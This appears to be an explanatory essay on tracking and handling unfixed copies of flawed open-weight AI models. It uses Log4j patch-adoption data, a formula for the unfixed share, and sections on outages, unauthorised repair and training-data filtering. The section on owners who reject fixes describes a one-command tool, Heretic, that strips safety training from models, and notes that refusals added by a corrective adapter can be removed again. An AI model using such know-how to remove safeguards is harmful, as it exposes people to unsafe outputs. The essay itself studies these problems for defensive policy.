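A duty limited to sellers would be easier to justify and enforce, but it would miss many important copies. It would not apply to people who give models away, even though a free model can have thousands of users and some of these people have removed a model's safeguards.

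## Measuring adoption and handling copies never fixed

Even a well-run effort leaves some copies unfixed. Estimating how many remain, and how much people use them, helps a developer decide whether to send another reminder, ask hosting companies for help, or stop.

### A formula for the unfixed share

Owners who install a fix mostly do so early, and some never do. A simple formula allows for both:

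unfixed share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *s* is the share of copies whose owners never install the fix, and *t* is the time since the fix came out. Among owners who will install the fix but haven't yet, the half-life *h* is the time it takes for half of them to install it.

Suppose a flawed base model has 400 derivatives, *s* is 0.3 and *h* is 30 days. The owners of 120 models never act. Of the other 280 models, 140 are still unfixed after 30 days, 70 after 60 days and 35 after 90 days. In total, 120 + 35 = 155 models, or 39%, are still unfixed after 90 days.

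The next table shows how many models would remain unfixed if the developer could halve either the half-life or the share that never gets the fix:

| Days since the fix | *s* = 0.3, *h* = 30 | *s* = 0.3, *h* = 15 | *s* = 0.15, *h* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 260 | 190 | 230 |
| 90 | 155 | 124 | 103 |
| 180 | 124 | 120 | 65 |

Speeding up the willing owners helps most in the first month. After that, the developer gains more by reaching models whose owners would otherwise never act. A ready-made adapter might shorten the half-life, but lowering *s* usually requires a change that takes effect without the owner's attention, such as a new default setting.

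Nobody knows *s* at the start, because an owner who will act in six months looks the same as one who never will. The total of 400 is uncertain too, because only about a quarter of the repositories on Hugging Face have usable information about their parent model. If the developer found the 400 derivatives from such declarations alone, the real family could have around 1,550 members. Makers who keep poor records are probably also slower to install fixes.

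### Weighting by use

Now suppose that 20 of the 400 models carry 90% of use, in equal parts, and the other 380 share the remaining 10% equally. After 90 days, the owners of 18 of the popular models have installed the fix. The two that remain carry 9% of use. The other 153 unfixed models carry 153/380 of 10%, or about 4%. So about 13% of use is still exposed, although 39% of the models are unfixed. Fixing the last two popular models would reduce exposure more than fixing the other 153.

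The share of use is the right measure for accidental harm, such as wrong advice about medicines. It is misleading when someone is looking for a copy with the flaw, because a single obscure one is enough. For that kind of flaw, cutting the number of unfixed copies from 155 to 10 makes one only a little harder to find, and the developer shouldn't present 13% exposure as a success.

### What outsiders can check

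Outsiders could count servers with Heartbleed because a vulnerable server's reply revealed the flaw. Log4Shell is harder to scan for. A tester can send a website the same kind of lookup expression an attacker would use, containing the address of the tester's own server, and wait to see whether the website contacts that server. Contact proves that the flaw is there, but a website that makes no contact may still be vulnerable, because it may log some other piece of text or a firewall may block the outgoing connection. These scans also miss systems on internal networks.

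Scanning also makes attacks harder to count. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) traced about three-fifths of the Log4Shell attack traffic it observed in one week of August 2026 to a commercial service that scans for vulnerable systems.

Outsiders can inspect model files on a hub and send questions to public chatbots. For a private model, they depend on the owner to say whether it has been fixed, and many owners don't. *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* (Dhavase, 2023) analysed the public list of affected software that CISA opened in December 2021. About a third of the 2,100 vendors on it had fixed the flaw. For more than half, nobody had recorded whether they were affected or had fixed it.

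A developer should report such unknowns separately. If 200 of the 400 owners say they have installed the fix, tests show that another 80 owners' models still have the flaw, and nothing is known about the other 120, the unfixed share is between 20% and 50%.

Some of the 200 reports of a fix may also be wrong. During the Year 2000 effort, managers sometimes reported repairs as finished when they had only signed a contract for them. The developer could test a random 50 of the 200 models. If five still had the flaw, the best estimate would be that 20 of the 200 reports were wrong, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be from 7 to 44.

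### Five years of Log4j downloads

Download counts are easy to get, but they are as poor a measure of use for software as they are for models. One download of the corrected Log4j may end up on a thousand servers, while a build system may fetch the old version every night for a test program that nobody uses. An abandoned server that has run the same vulnerable program since 2021 generates no downloads. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* lists automated builds, neglected projects, and tests by researchers and attackers as the likely reasons vulnerable versions were still being downloaded in early 2022.

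It's easy to confuse installations with downloads. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gave the vulnerable share of "active Log4j installations" in 2024. The figure came from Sonatype, which runs the Java repository Maven Central and whose other Log4j figures count downloads.

Those figures are still the longest record of the clean-up. Progress was rapid in the first month, and by the time IT Pro published *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, many companies were moving to the newest versions. Later figures come from Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) and Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026).

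| Period | Vulnerable share of downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021, at disclosure | Over 99% | Woollacott |
| January 2022 | Nearly half | IT Pro |
| February 4 to March 10, 2022 | 41% | HEAL Security |
| 2024 | 13% | SC Media |
| 2025 | 13% | Sonatype |
| 2026 | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |
| Latest count, reported December 8, 2026 | 10.3% | Woollacott |

In the latest count, about 2.49 million of 24.3 million Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions. The count probably covers a single month, since developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025.

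These figures also show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that willing owners act at a steady rate. If somebody had fitted it to the first month's fall and correctly guessed that about 10% of downloads would stay vulnerable, it would have predicted a vulnerable share of roughly 20% for February and early March 2022. The actual share was twice that. Careful owners act first and the slower ones remain, so a forecast based on the first few weeks will probably be too optimistic.

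Most of the remaining downloads are avoidable. Sonatype estimates that about 95% of the vulnerable components people download, including Log4j, already have a safer version. It blames the continued downloads on forgotten dependencies, indirect dependencies that nobody feels responsible for, and security tools that report a flaw without naming the version to install. In the ten countries with the most developers, the vulnerable share of Log4j downloads in 2025 ranged from 8% to 29%. The flaw received worldwide publicity, so local habits and tools presumably explain some of the difference.

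Two security companies looked inside running or finished programs instead. According to IT Pro's *Log4j*, Veracode examined 38,278 applications that contained Log4j about two years after the disclosure and found the original flaw in 2.8% of them. According to IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*, Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications in late 2024. The companies probably had different customers and different definitions of "vulnerable", because Log4j had several later flaws, which is a more likely explanation than the share quadrupling in a year. Both samples leave out owners who don't pay for security checks, so we can't tell from either how many vulnerable copies exist.

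### More flaws than owners can fix

An owner who hasn't installed a fix may have too many other fixes waiting. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two counts of the flaws published in 2026: one company's 100,222 on November 13 and another tracker's 97,664 the next morning. Both are more than double the 48,150 published in all of 2025. Most of the growth comes from people using AI to search for flaws.

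Microsoft's monthly security updates covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026. In October they covered 1,415, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Reading about each flaw for ten minutes would take one person nearly six working weeks, and the next batch would be out before they finished. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install fixes, according to Hendrix and Faler, but a bicycle shop can't do that.

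Attackers exploit only a small fraction of these flaws. When Microsoft published its October list, attackers were known to have exploited one of the 1,415. Across all software, about 1.4% of flaws are exploited, and that share has stayed stable while the total has grown. An owner can therefore fix flaws with evidence of attacks first and let many others wait. This approach works badly for a flaw in a model's behaviour, which may have no CVE number.

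Sonatype's *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line* followed the same set of business applications from June 2022 to June 2026. By the end, the average application had more than four times as many serious known flaws as at the start, mainly because people had found more flaws in components it already used. Owners had become much faster at resolving flaws, and more than half of those they resolved were gone within a day. Yet nearly half of the serious flaws in the earliest group Sonatype tracked were still open after more than a year.

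In the formula, *h* was about a day and *s* could have been close to 0.5. This reading is rough, because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of flaws and Sonatype sells tools for managing flaws. But it suggests that speeding up the quickest owners would achieve little.

The load may ease. Cisco's Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI tools have worked through old code. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs in November that the number of patches there had peaked.

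### The November outages

Installing a fix can also break a system, which gives owners a respectable reason to wait. Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365 | A failed server upgrade, linked to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer |
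| November 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which stopped US flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| November 17 | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

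Officials tied only the NSA's outage to a particular security fix. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert in October had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance." DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

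The other cases are less clear. Microsoft didn't explain the purpose of its network fix, so it may have had nothing to do with security. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the aviation agency was investigating its failure with a contractor that had been installing a new router.

Officials were firmer about whether the outages were an attack, and the White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated one. Clayton told Congress the same day that people should expect such trouble while the rate of patching and upgrading was rising, especially on networks that combine old and new equipment. This general explanation didn't attribute the other outages to security fixes. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin also proposed asking companies to warn their customers before big upgrades, according to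 Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026).

An independent review might determine how much of this came from rushed patching, but the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, has had no members since January 2025.

Until somebody does such a review, the outages are weak evidence that security patching is dangerous in general. But they show why a cautious owner tests a patch before installing it. A developer who publishes a model fix should tell owners how to go back to the old version if something breaks. If the fix is an adapter, the owner can simply remove it.

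### Isolating, shielding and retiring

An owner who can't install a fix can still limit the harm. For example, a hospital with a scanner whose maker no longer updates the software can disconnect it from the internet and allow only two named computers to reach it. This is less convenient for staff, and the protection fails if an intruder gets into either computer. The owner of an unfixed chatbot could similarly restrict it to trained staff and stop it from sending emails or running code.

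Someone other than the owner can put a shield in front of the system. CrowdSec, a company that helps owners block malicious traffic, had a rule for detecting Java4Shell attacks ready 14 hours after the announcement. Few owners can test and install a new version of Java that fast. But the rule recognises known forms of the attack and may miss one written differently. An outside filter on a model's answers has the same limitation. A shield can also make the owner feel safe enough to drop the repair, so it should have a review date.

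Retirement means switching the old system off and moving its work elsewhere. This removes the flaw for good but can cost more than any patch, especially if the owner has to fine-tune a new base model. A hub could retire abandoned models more cheaply by hiding them from search results when the maker hasn't responded for several months. It could still give researchers the files on request, because published experiments may depend on them.

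If the licence allows it, anyone with the skill can add a corrective adapter to an abandoned model and publish the result, much as a Linux distributor might backport a fix. Users then have to find the corrected copy and decide whether to trust a stranger's version. The hub could help by testing it and linking to it from the old page.

### Repairing a system without permission

Changing a copy on the owner's own machine is different, because US and British law generally make it a crime to access someone's computer without permission, even with good intentions.

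Some people have tried to repair other owners' computers without permission. In August 2003 a worm called Welchia spread through the same Windows flaw as the harmful Blaster worm. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and then scanned for more machines to repair. The scanning traffic overloaded networks, including Air Canada's.

The FBI took a narrower approach in April 2021, when a US court allowed it to delete malicious programs from hundreds of servers without asking the owners first. Attackers had used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to install these programs, which let them return to a server later. The FBI didn't install Microsoft's patch or look for other malicious software, and it tried to inform the owners afterwards.

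People who defend such operations point out that a hijacked server can be used against strangers who never agreed to the risk, and that its owner may be impossible to reach. Critics reply that an outsider can't know what depends on the system. If Clayton's account is right, the NSA took down its own network by patching it, and it had its own staff on hand to deal with the consequences. An outsider would know far less about the systems in a factory or a clinic than the NSA knew about its own. Owners also can't easily tell a helpful intruder from a criminal, so they would have to investigate every such repair as a break-in.

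Owners can avoid most of the dispute by giving permission in advance, either by turning on automatic updates or by signing a hosting contract that allows emergency repairs. OpenAI's question about an owner who has lost access to a system is also easier to answer, because that owner wants the repair. When the owner hasn't given permission, a court order at least lets a judge decide and limits what the repairer may do.

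The case for changing people's private AI models this way is weak. A patch can make a model worse, and the outsider could not test the result. The owner could also restore the old file in a minute.

### Owners who reject the fix

Some copies remain unfixed because their owners want them that way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies that others had made to run on ordinary computers.

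That is over 12,000 models, or about 0.4% of the repositories on the site at the time. Two earlier counts, both from 2025, were 8,608 and about 11,000. The three studies used different search methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. Stokel-Walker's count for July 2026 was lower partly because it relied on tags.

The monthly figures within the 10a Labs study are better evidence of growth. Makers published about 89 original models a month until Weidmann's removal tool, Heretic, came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Earlier methods required some understanding of a model's internals, while Heretic needs only a single command. The researchers used one AI model to classify the repositories and no person checked the results, so the totals are approximate.

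A tool like this can also undo a fix. If a corrective adapter works by making a model refuse certain requests, someone can apply the adapter and then remove the refusals.

The formula assumes a fixed number of models, but people may keep publishing new derivatives of the flawed version. If they published one every day and never fixed these new models, the earlier example would have 245 unfixed models after 90 days instead of 155. The developer can slow this growth by withdrawing the old base model from its official page and making the corrected one the default.

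Withdrawing the uncensored models themselves achieves less. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually under other people's accounts, and some were also on Ollama. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so a hub could remove a large share of them by acting against very few people. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three accounts. 10a Labs argues that such models survive removals because copies exist elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how many survived this removal.

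Some of these owners might accept a fix that doesn't change what the model refuses, such as one that corrects drug doses. Developers could therefore publish such fixes separately from any change that makes the model refuse more.

No notice, filter or hub rule affects a copy on a disconnected laptop, and nobody can count such copies.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

For some dangers, a developer can avoid relying on owners by limiting what the model learns before release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models from scratch on data filtered to remove information that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models were much weaker on this subject, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They stayed weaker even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text.

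If all 400 derivatives came from a base model trained on filtered data, no owner would need to read an email or install anything. Removing a model's refusals would not restore the missing knowledge. Someone could restore it by collecting the right text and paying for a good deal of training. If they then published the retrained model, everyone else could use it without repeating that work.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so a search tool might supply what the weights lack. Filtering may also make a model less useful to people who study diseases for good reasons. It can't help with models that already have the knowledge. A developer could try to remove an ability from those models after training, which is the subject of *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), but owners would have to install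 the result like any other fix.

Above all, the developer has to know before training which knowledge is dangerous. People find many flaws only after release, and some of these flaws have nothing to do with dangerous knowledge. For example, a model that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine needs better information about medicines, and leaving the subject out of its training would probably make its advice worse.
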